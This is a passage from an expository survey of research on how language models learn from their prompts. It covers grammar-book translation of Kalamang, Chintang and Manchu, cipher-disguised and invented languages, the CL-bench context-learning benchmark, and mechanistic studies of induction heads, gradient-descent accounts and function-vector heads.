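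The worked analyses improved most models' translations, especially from Chintang, where one small Gemma model gained 11.9 points on chrF. The gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model had mixed results. Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the analysis also shows the model which word belongs with which and where each rule applies. A human annotator worked that out, and it may be the hardest part of the task. Models trained to write such analyses themselves learned the format but often got the content wrong, and their translations improved less.

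In *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026) use an English sentence to show why word meanings may not be enough for translation. Someone who doesn't know English grammar and looks up each word of "the just judges pen firm drafts" could arrange the meanings into "The firm judges just pen drafts." They added grammatical analyses to dictionary entries for five languages, including Chintang and Xibe, and tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra. The models translated better with the analyses than with the dictionary alone. Analyses by human annotators helped more than those generated by a program, but the program's analyses also helped consistently.

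These experiments qualify the conclusion that models can't use grammar. A model may fail to benefit from 500 pages of description and still benefit from a short analysis of the sentence it is working on. Both are supplied in the prompt, but with the analysis, someone else has already found the rules and decided where they apply.

### Whether Kalamang is still unseen

Developers have been able to include Kalamang in their training data for years. Visser's dictionary, which contains the test sentences, has been online since November 2020, and her grammar and the benchmark went online later. Thronson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that even leading models can't translate the language unaided, but they cited the original benchmark paper from 2024. Ravikumar and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 12.0, about what a model gets for fluent but unrelated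 English.

Aycock and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether a model has seen the test sentences if it scores poorly without the book. This is reasonable for a practical comparison, but a low score doesn't rule out that the book helps the model recall something stored in its weights. A stricter test would remove a random half of the vocabulary from the dictionary, the examples and the explanations. If the model could still translate removed words that it couldn't guess from the context or from Indonesian, it must have learned them in training.

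A model trained enough on the grammar would not need it in the prompt. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, generated thousands of practice questions from about 50,000 tokens of the Kalamang material and trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to answer them without that material in its prompt. On Kalamang and two other tasks, the trained models did about as well as, or better than, the original model with the material in its prompt. The same Kalamang sentence can therefore test learning from the prompt in one model and recall in another, so each new model needs to be tested without the book.

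## Enciphered languages and invented rules

Once a language like Kalamang enters a model's training data, researchers can no longer use it to test whether the model can learn from its prompt. They can avoid this by enciphering a language with a new key or by inventing a language. The words are then new to the model, but the researchers still know the correct answers. For example, someone who enciphers a French phrase can check the model's English translation against the meaning of the original phrase. If the enciphered language ends up on the web, they can encipher the original again with a new key.

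Some linguistics puzzles also disguise their languages. The solver gets a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and has to work out enough of the grammar to translate others. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes puzzles taken from or inspired by linguistics competitions. The creators of these puzzles told Marmonier and colleagues that the languages were disguised by hand, which doesn't give the same guarantee as a random key. The puzzles also don't explain any grammar, so they only test learning from parallel sentences.

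### What a cipher leaves intact

Marmonier and colleagues wanted languages that were new to a model but as regular as a real one. Their cipher replaces each letter of a French text with a code of one or two letters. One of their published examples uses a key with these entries:

| French letter | e | j | l | n | p | s | u | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | o | xa | xe | b | k | w | zu | he |

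The cipher replaces each letter of *les jeux* ("the games") in order. In *les*, *l* becomes *xe*, *e* becomes *o* and *s* becomes *w*, giving *xeow*. In *jeux*, *j* becomes *xa*, *e* becomes *o*, *u* becomes *zu* and *x* becomes *he*, giving *xaozuhe*. The table shows this phrase and three related ones.

| English | French | Enciphered |
|---|---|---|
| the game | le jeu | xeo xaozu |
| the games | les jeux | xeow xaozuhe |
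| the tyre | le pneu | xeo kbozu |
| the tyres | les pneus | xeow kbozuw |

The cipher preserves French grammar. The article comes before the noun and has its own plural form. The word for "game" forms its plural with *-he*, which stands for the French *-x*. The word for "tyre" is an exception and takes *-w*, which stands for *-s*. The plural article also ends in *-w*, because the cipher encodes each letter the same way everywhere. But the words no longer look French, so a model that has learned *jeu* has no obvious basis for connecting it with *xaozu*.

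A modern cipher would be useless for this purpose, because it scrambles a text so thoroughly that two forms of the same word no longer look alike. But with a simple cipher, the model might decipher the text and translate from French. Marmonier and colleagues made deciphering harder by giving two-letter codes to between 20% and 75% of the letters, depending on the key. They also tried some items on three models more capable than the one in their main experiment, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none deciphered the languages.

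For half of the French items, the researchers reversed the whole phrase before replacing the letters. *Les jeux* becomes *xuej sel*, which the key above turns into *hezuoxa woxe*. The article follows its noun and the plural ending becomes a prefix, so the researchers had to rewrite much of the French grammar to describe this mirrored language.

### Manchu in disguise

*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a cipher to test how much Manchu models had already learned, a year before the same group's work on Xibe and Chintang. Manchu was an official language of China under the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1911, but by the 1980s it had only a few hundred native speakers. Scholars have described it in detail, and its written form is nearly identical to that of Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers. A model's training data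 could therefore have included some Manchu.

The test had 337 Manchu sentences to translate into English, most of them from the diary of a 17th-century soldier. A program split the words into stems and suffixes and looked them up. The researchers then added one kind of material after another to GPT-4o's prompt, with these results:

| Material in the prompt | chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9 |
| Dictionary entries for the words | 31.8 |
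| Also explanations of the suffixes | 32.9 |
| Also set phrases from the dictionary | 32.7 |
| Also ten similar sentence pairs | 33.7 |
| Also excerpts from a detailed grammar, with examples | 33.8 |

One short sentence shows what the dictionary contributed. Given only the meanings of the words, GPT-4o translated *gvsai ejen jiha* as "the ruler of the banner comes". With the suffixes explained, it changed "comes" to "came". With the set phrases, it wrote "the Lieutenant-General came", which is correct because *gvsai ejen* is a military rank. The set phrases did not raise the average chrF score, which compares letters, but they raised the score on another measure, which compares the meanings of sentences.

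Ten sentence pairs chosen at random added only 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 for ten similar ones. Excerpts from a shorter grammar lowered the score by 0.6 points. The experiment shows that further grammar was of little use to a model that already had good examples and suffix explanations, which are themselves a piece of grammar. This finding is narrower than Pei and colleagues' conclusion that grammars hardly help.

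To remove any prior knowledge of Manchu, the researchers replaced every vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and every consonant with the next consonant, so *amban* became *encep*. They enciphered the test sentences, dictionary entries and sentence pairs, but left out the grammar because its excerpts mix Manchu with English.

All six models tended to score slightly lower on the enciphered sentences, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell noticeably more than the others. Pei and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' training data included some Manchu, and suggested that DeepSeek-V3's included the most because its developers trained it on a large amount of Chinese text. In one sentence about horses, the prompt gave the word for "horse" but didn't explain the plural suffix. The model wrote "horses" when translating the original and "horse" when translating the enciphered version. It had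 apparently learned the suffix in training but couldn't recognise it in enciphered form.

Prior knowledge may not explain the whole drop. The cipher also changes the names of people and places in the diary, which a translator would normally copy, so a model could lose points even if it had never known any Manchu. Either way, the models kept most of their performance on the enciphered sentences. Scores rose with model size on both the enciphered and the original sentences. On the originals, the Llama models ranged from 10.0 with one billion weights to 31.0 with 70 billion.

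Pei and colleagues disguised the Manchu with a single, simple shift of the alphabet, which is weaker than a random key. A model could in theory reverse the shift, although the *Rashid* experiments suggest that models rarely decipher text unless told to. A model that reversed it could still have used its knowledge of Manchu, so the drop in scores is some evidence that this didn't happen.

### Rules that the examples don't show

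In December 2024, Marmonier and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 14 grammatical tasks with 100 items each. Each item was at most one sentence long and had its own cipher key. The prompts contained dictionary entries alone, dictionary entries with grammar passages, or dictionary entries with only the translated examples from those passages. The grammar passages came from Wikipedia articles on French and Latin, with the French and Latin words enciphered and the English text left readable.

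The French word for "coral", *corail*, shows why the explanations could matter. Its plural is *coraux*. The grammar explains that most nouns in *-ail* change this ending to *-aux*, and it lists *corail* among them. The translated examples include only one plural of a noun in *-ail*, the exception *rails*. A model that relies on the examples would probably write the enciphered form of *corails*, which is wrong.

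The table gives the percentage of correct translations from English when the model could reason in writing. The last column is for a version the researchers had fine-tuned on similar tasks. An answer had to match the reference exactly, except that it lost only half a mark for a misplaced French adjective, and word order didn't matter in the Latin-based sentences.

| Task | Example before enciphering | Examples only | Grammar | Grammar, fine-tuned model |
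|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | les coraux | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| With masculine adjectives | les nouveaux jeux | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| With feminine adjectives | les jolies maisons | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | nous choisirions | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb and plural noun | elle admirait les coraux | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Participle agreement | les croix que nous avons choisies | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Simple Latin sentence | equus piratam timet | 1 | 3 | 3 |

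With dictionary entries alone, the model got every item wrong in this direction, before and after fine-tuning. This is expected, because an entry for "coral" doesn't help the model guess the word for "the". The grammar helped far more than the examples did, but only on the easier tasks. Averaged over all 14 tasks, accuracy was 1.8% with the examples and 9.5% with the grammar. Feminine adjectives were much harder than masculine ones because the dictionary lists the masculine form, so the model had to make the adjective feminine before making it plural.

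The grammar was also better for translation into English, where the model needs to recognise endings but not produce them. When the model reasoned in writing, it translated all 100 plural nouns correctly with the grammar and 68 with the examples. The averages for all tasks were 32.4% with the grammar and 22.8% with the examples.

Part of this advantage may come from the grammar's extra word forms rather than its explanations. The grammar shows that *jeu* becomes *jeux* ("games"). The list of examples contains only *jeux*, because that is the form with a translation, so a reader cannot see which part of the word marks the plural. A fairer comparison would have included the singular forms in both prompts.

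In Aycock and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the explanations in the Kalamang grammar added almost nothing to its examples. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Marmonier and colleagues tested rules that the examples often fail to illustrate, while the Kalamang test used ordinary sentences, in which vocabulary mattered most. The scoring also differed. A wrong plural ending lowers a chrF score by a few points but makes an answer entirely wrong under exact matching. GPT-4o-mini also received passages chosen for the task, whereas Gemini had to find the relevant rule in a whole book. An explanation seems to help when it contains something the examples don't and the model can easily find it.

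### What fine-tuning added

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 5,000 prompts with French-based languages, most of them with the reasoning written out. Each prompt had a new key, and the grammar passages were paraphrases of those in the test. With the grammar in the prompt, average accuracy in translating from English rose from 9.5% to 62.9%. With only the examples, it stayed below 2%. The model had learned how to apply this kind of grammar, but it still had to find the words and endings in its prompt, since training could not reveal the keys of the test items.

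Translation into English is less well protected against shortcuts. With dictionary entries alone and no written reasoning, accuracy on plural nouns rose from 0% to 81%. The answers are phrases such as "the corals", so a model that has learned to expect this form needs only the noun, which the dictionary supplies.

The skill didn't carry over to Latin-based languages, which were left out of the training. When translating from English with the grammar and written reasoning, the model scored between 0% and 3% on the four Latin tasks, both before and after fine-tuning. When it translated into English, its average accuracy over all kinds of prompt fell from 10.25% to 1.33% after fine-tuning. Among the French tasks, skills carried over only from complex tasks to simpler ones. A model trained only on some of the most complex tasks got 92% of the plural nouns right, but accuracy on participle agreement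 stayed at 0% after training on the simpler tasks, until the model practised it.

Marmonier and colleagues concluded that a model can learn from explanations, but that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't give it a general ability to do so. They tested only one small model from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 may well do better on the complex tasks.

### How much of a disguised language is new

One can object that a model that knows French already knows how enciphered French works. The cipher changes every word and ending but keeps the two genders, the agreement between articles and nouns, and the irregular plurals. The model may even be able to identify the language as French from the explanations, which are in English and mention details such as a group of exactly seven nouns with an irregular plural, a standard item in French textbooks.

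The failure on Latin supports this objection, since the fine-tuned model could apply new keys to French grammar but could not apply a different grammar. The original GPT-4o-mini also found mirrored French harder than ordinary French. With the grammar but no written reasoning, it correctly translated into English 49.8% of the items based on ordinary French and 29.2% of those based on mirrored French. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that models may handle real languages better than altered ones.

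However, the model could learn much of the reversed language. With the grammar and written reasoning, it formed 62% of the reversed plurals correctly from English, compared with 70% of the ordinary ones, even though the plural marker was a prefix and the article followed the noun. The model could not have known the prefix from French, because it was different for each key. The objection therefore limits the result but does not refute it. The ciphers show that a model can learn new words and endings from its prompt, but only the reversed items give some evidence that it can learn a new structure.

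Real languages have the same limitation. Kalamang's object ending is unfamiliar, but many languages mark objects in some way. An experimenter could test structure more strictly by tossing a coin to set each rule of a grammar, such as whether adjectives come before nouns or whether plurals take a prefix or a suffix. Twenty such choices would give about a million possible grammars, although many would resemble some real language.

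### Languages with unnatural rules

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented rules that are rare or unknown in natural languages. They described the rules in English and gave the models no example outputs. They wanted to refute a strong reading of the term "stochastic parrot", which comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. On that reading, a model's behaviour depends only on surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to appear together.

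The researchers tested four models in five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each set-up produced 50 outputs for each of seven tasks. The researchers worded most prompts in several ways so that the results would depend less on any one phrasing.

Three of the tasks asked for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for it in English. The second also asked for an English story, but the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that only repeats what it has just seen should use the rare pairs about equally often in the second and third tasks.

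GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with reasoning did not do this. After the researchers removed comments and other extra text from the outputs, rare pairs made up a median of 57% to 71% of the letter pairs in the new language, but at most 2.1% in the English stories that followed the list. Rare pairs were still more common in those stories than in stories written without the list, so the list had some effect. Llama used hardly any rare pairs in any task, and its results for the second and third tasks did not reliably differ.

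The story test controls well for copying, but it is easy to pass because it doesn't measure whether the output tells a story. A model can string the listed pairs together without expressing any meaning and still pass.

Two other tasks required a second, irrelevant verb next to every verb, marked with the ending *-qw*. One version of the instructions added that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first and feel random. This made the paired verbs less similar in meaning for every set-up, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly, which suggests that meeting both demands was difficult. English text almost never contains such pairs, so following the instruction meant producing text that the models would normally treat as unlikely.

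The last two tasks were translations between invented systems, with about 15 rules in one and 17 in the other. In the first, the endings for the three tenses exchange roles:

| Tense | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copies *-qw* from the original would turn a past event into a future one. The model also has to change the words and their order while preserving who is related to whom. In the second translation task, the answer is mostly digits and punctuation marks and shares no characters with the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. Some substitutions are familiar, though, such as "2" for "two".

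On the first translation task, all five set-ups came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes got it exactly right. On the second, its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Random strings are a low standard because an answer in the right format could beat them even with most of its meaning wrong. The exact matches are much better evidence because so many rules make a chance match very unlikely.

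Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. If even one model clearly goes beyond surface patterns, the claim that language models cannot do so is false, however often that model fails on other attempts. The researchers don't claim to know how reliable the ability is or what internal representations produce it, nor do they equate it with human understanding. They chose the models for different reasons, so they can't tell from the results which differences in size or training caused the differences in performance. They accept that anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns may be abstract enough.

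The evidence that the rules were new is good, though weaker than it is for a random key. The researchers searched eight public collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The unpublished training data of GPT-4o or Qwen could still contain similar material, but these particular combinations of rules seem unlikely to appear there.

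### Invented laws, manuals and data

Most of what people want a model to learn from a prompt is neither a language nor a cipher. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) covers a wider range, with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context is material such as a legal code, the rules of a game, a product manual or a table of measurements. Together with the task and instructions, it averages about 10,000 tokens. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half of the tasks come in sequences where later ones depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

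In one example, the context is the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send dangerous goods in gusty wind and asks the model to bypass the safety checks with a command the manual doesn't contain. The model should refuse and write a safe procedure using only the documented commands. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly but left out the required request for airspace and never entered the drone's number or destination. It met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

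A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model solves it only by meeting all of them. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and people who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with more than 90% of them. The ten models tested at release solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best was GPT-5.1 itself with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. A model can score low even if it has learned most of the context, because one that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 17 criteria of a typical task only about 24% of the time.

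Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context and 62% misapplied it, with many doing both. 35% also had formatting errors, which often have little to do with learning. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Scores fell as the material got longer.

The models had the most trouble when they had to find a pattern themselves. They solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks based on experimental data, observations or simulations, about six points less than in tasks where the context states the rules or procedures. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on applying regulations, but most models solved less than 15% of those on invented mathematical systems. All ten models are older than the leading models of October 2026, so these scores show where models stood at the start of the year.

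Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, but this doesn't show that all of the material was new. Many criteria refer to details of the documents, so a model that wasn't given the documents would fail even if it had learned most of the facts in training. One published criterion requires the budget of the film *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* "as stated in Source 1". The budget is public, so a model could have learned it in training, but it couldn't identify Source 1 without the context.

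Experts invented some of the contexts and created others by altering existing material, such as historical events or scientific definitions. They built the rest from real material that is specialised or recent, such as product manuals and new research findings. Dou and colleagues claim only that this material is poorly represented in training data. Altered material gives the clearest evidence of learning from the prompt, because a model that relies on its training will give the original answer. Success on specialised material is weaker evidence, since the model's training data may include the same manual or a similar one.

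Even wholly invented material builds on what models know. For example, one of the scientific tasks uses data on charged particles that obey ordinary physics. Dou and colleagues accept this, saying that the context supplies the new knowledge and the model supplies the ability to reason with it.

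## How fixed weights apply a mapping read from the prompt

A network's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt, so whatever it takes from the prompt has to be in its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before without any change to its circuits, because they contain a procedure for adding instead of a list of sums. Researchers have worked out in detail how a few comparable procedures work inside language models.

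### Looking up earlier tokens

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Information moves between positions through components called attention heads. From each vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value, using weights that training has fixed. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and copies mainly from those that match. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the output of a head at position *j* is

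$$\text{output}_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{e^{q_j \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{m \le j} e^{q_j \cdot k_m}}.$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values. The shares *a<sub>ji</sub>* add up to one, and a head "attends to" the positions with the largest shares.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a prompt consists of the random words "lamp moss kite drum lamp", and the model has to predict the next word.

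1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The vector at "moss" now also records that "lamp" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "lamp". It therefore attends to "moss".
3. The induction head copies "moss" to the current position, which makes "moss" more likely as the next token.

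If the prompt had started with "lamp drum", the same weights would have predicted "drum". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the circuit doesn't need to store any of them. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. When a random sequence repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability. In GPT-2, they saw signs of another mechanism with the same result, in which an early head copies the position of the first "lamp" and the induction head attends to the next position.

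Lampinen and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which a network learns to store a vector and output it after a delay. After training, it can do this with vectors it has never seen.

An induction head is enough to apply cipher key entries that the prompt has already shown. If *t* was followed by its code *z* earlier in the prompt, the next *t* leads to *z*. Labelling film reviews requires more, because a new review doesn't repeat an old one word for word. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found one that helped with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The digit stood for one of four combinations, such as a month with a fruit or a colour with an animal. The model had to combine knowledge stored in its weights, such as that grapes are fruit, with the digits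 given in the prompt. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination, and it could often ignore lines that shared a word but had a different combination.

The evidence that induction heads matter is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated nearly all of this advantage. They did not run this removal test on their large models, for which most of the evidence is correlational. They also selected the heads they presented as examples of more abstract behaviour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger language models. It reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion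 weights predicted new synthetic sequences no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

### Fitting a function with attention

Copying can't solve every task. Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown function, (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → −1, and asks for its value at (1,1). That input is new, so there is no answer to copy. A standard method is to assume the function is linear, meaning it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Gradient descent then finds the weights by repeatedly changing them in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

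von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can do the same as one step of this method. Let *w* be the weights of the linear function, which are separate from the weights of the network. The squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Its gradient is the sum of (*w*·*x<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)*x<sub>i</sub>* over the examples. A step of size η against the gradient, starting from *w*<sub>0</sub>, gives

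$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\, x_i.$$

The prediction for a new input *x<sub>q</sub>* is then

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = w_0 \cdot x_q + \sum_i \eta\,(y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that omits the exponentials and the division, so a head outputs the sum of *v<sub>i</sub>*(*k<sub>i</sub>*·*q*). This matches the sum in the last equation if the key is the example input *x<sub>i</sub>*, the query is the new input *x<sub>q</sub>*, and the value is the error η(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *w*<sub>0</sub>·*x<sub>i</sub>*). A head with fixed weights can compute each of these from the example. It produces the prediction directly, without computing *w*<sub>1</sub> explicitly.

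With starting weights of zero and a step size of 1, the two examples give:

| Example | Value | Key · query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) → 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) → −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to a prediction of 1. Gradient descent gives the same prediction, since the new weights are 2(1,0) − 1(0,1) = (2,−1), and (2,−1)·(1,1) = 1. Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so they would need a step size of 2 for the same result.

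One step is enough here because the two inputs don't overlap. If the examples were (1,0) → 2 and (1,1) → 1, which fit the same function, a step of size 1 would give weights of (3,1), and the function would predict 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 1. Several smaller steps would be needed to approach the right weights, and a network can make them by using several layers.

This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on prompts that each contained ten examples of a new random linear function. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. When the inputs were larger than those in training, both methods got worse in the same way. The researchers also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for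 scale, and the resulting layer worked as well as either. This is strong evidence that the trained layer used the same algorithm, because averaging the weights of two layers that used unrelated algorithms would probably have made the predictions worse.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up learning. In another experiment, each example's input and output were separate tokens, as they would be in text. A two-layer network appeared to use its first layer to join each input with its output, much as a previous-token head does, and its second layer to perform one step of gradient descent.

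### Whether language models do this

Von Oswald and colleagues tested small networks trained on regression. They hypothesised that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Language models, by contrast, train on text and use ordinary attention. When the small networks used ordinary attention, their behaviour still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

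*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also distinguishes what a transformer can compute from what it learns to compute. It cites experiments as evidence that networks do learn gradient descent, but those experiments again used networks trained on random linear regression problems. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dai and others extended this idea in 2023 by describing in-context learning in large GPT models as implicit fine-tuning. The experiments by Dai and others used language tasks, but their mathematics still assumed linear attention.

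*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compares two copies of a language model, one given demonstrations in its prompt and the other fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. If prompting were equivalent to fine-tuning, the two copies should behave alike. Experiments described earlier suggest that they often don't. Gemini translated Kalamang much better with sentence pairs in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, while fine-tuned models handled swapped "Yes" and "No" labels better than prompted models did.

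The order of the demonstrations raises another problem for the gradient descent account. A gradient step over all examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. But Kossen and colleagues found that language models lean towards the rule shown last. This finding rules out only the simplest version of the account, because gradient descent that takes one example at a time could produce such a preference.

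In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, gradient descent changes the weights of a small linear function that exists only in the activations. A difference between prompting and fine-tuning the whole network is therefore strong evidence against calling in-context learning implicit fine-tuning, but only weak evidence against the idea that some layers fit a small function to the demonstrations. That narrower idea remains unproven for ordinary language tasks.

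### Reading a prompt as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues take a more general approach that works for any prompt and for ordinary attention. In a transformer, a small feed-forward network follows the attention layer and processes each position separately. Let *W* be the first weight matrix of this feed-forward network. Let *A*(*C*,*x*) be the attention layer's output for the last token *x* when the prompt also contains the context *C*, and *A*(*x*) its output without that context. The context then has the same effect as removing it and adding the following matrix to *W*:

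$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The proof takes one line. Since *A*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>*A*(*x*) is the squared length of *A*(*x*), multiplying Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) leaves *W*(*A*(*C*,*x*) − *A*(*x*)), and therefore

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big) = W A(C,x).$$

From that point on, the feed-forward network receives exactly the same numbers in both cases. For example, suppose that *W* leaves its input unchanged and that the context changes the attention output from (1,0) to (1,2). The formula gives

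$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this matrix added, *W* turns the context-free output (1,0) into (1,2).

Δ*W* has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, 8,000 numbers then determine all 16 million entries. Δ*W* is the smallest change to *W* that has the required effect. Most transformers also have connections that carry a layer's input past the feed-forward network, and Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, a vector, to account for these. They checked the result in a ten-layer network, where the outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

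Given this equivalence, a model's unchanged weights don't show that it learned nothing from the prompt. For any given question, the model's output with the context is exactly what a network with different weights would produce without it. If that network's answer counts as a product of learning, the model's fixed weights are no reason to judge the model's answer differently.

But the equivalence doesn't show that the model learned. The formula applies to any context, even random letters, and to any weights, even untrained ones. An untrained network that reads a grammar book also has a Δ*W*, but it still can't translate. To show that a model learned from its prompt, we need experiments, such as those with ciphers, labels and languages, that test whether the change improves its answers.

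The change also depends on *x*, so each new token needs its own Δ*W*, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that serves every later question. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the network never computes Δ*W*. They also show that adding tokens to the context one by one changes the implicit weights in steps that have the form of gradient descent. However, they point out that one can write any sequence of additions in that form, so the form alone is not evidence for the gradient-descent account.

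In their experiments with a network trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two changed the weights in similar directions. The researchers also looked for a single change to the weights that could replace a context for all questions. They fitted it to as many as 100 questions and tested it on 100 others. The more questions they used for fitting, the closer the results came to those of the network with the context. In these small networks, then, one fixed change to the weights could largely reproduce the effect of a context. The experiments don't show whether this works for a large language model given a grammar book.

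### What researchers find inside language models

Other researchers look for the mapping in a language model's activations. In one method, they average an attention head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as naming a country's capital. They then insert this average while the model reads a prompt with shuffled answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the task, which researchers call a function vector.

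Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed heads of each kind and tested the models on tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, especially in larger models. Some heads scored high as both kinds, so they also tried removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as removing random heads.

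Yin and Steinhardt trace most of this apparent disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to how in-context learning is measured. Induction heads had more effect on the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, while function-vector heads had more effect on accuracy with demonstrations. The type of task may matter too. Research on function vectors has mostly used familiar mappings, such as countries to capitals or English to French words, for which a function vector may only have to indicate which known task to perform, which would be task recognition. In the synthetic sequences, the model had to take the content itself from the prompt, and induction heads were essential.

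Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested a mapping that conflicts with what a model has learned. Their prompts gave sums that were all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model had to complete "3+3=" with 7. All six models they tested could do this to some degree, and two of them, with 8 and 14 billion weights, were almost always right after eight examples. The right answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models could not have copied it.

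They then traced the computation in Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Early layers seem to compute the ordinary answer, so the model predicts 2 after "1+1=". When the prompt continues with 3, previous-token heads detect the difference at that position. After "3+3=", another group of heads attends to the earlier answers and contributes the add-one operation. Ye and colleagues call these function-induction heads because they copy an operation from earlier in the prompt, as induction heads copy a token. Heads in the last two layers then appear to combine the operation with the ordinary sum.

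The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the outputs of six function-induction heads with those the same heads produce for ordinary sums. Accuracy on the off-by-one sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had almost no effect. Evidently the model still did ordinary arithmetic, and the prompt only added a correction at a late stage. Liu found something similar with wrong labels, where the correct answer ranked first midway through the computation.

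In a further test, the researchers took the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones and added them to the activations for a prompt such as "2=2, 3=". This shifted the model towards answering 4 instead of 3. Each head contributed a different part of the operation. One raised the probability of the next number, while others lowered the probability of the original number or the one below it.

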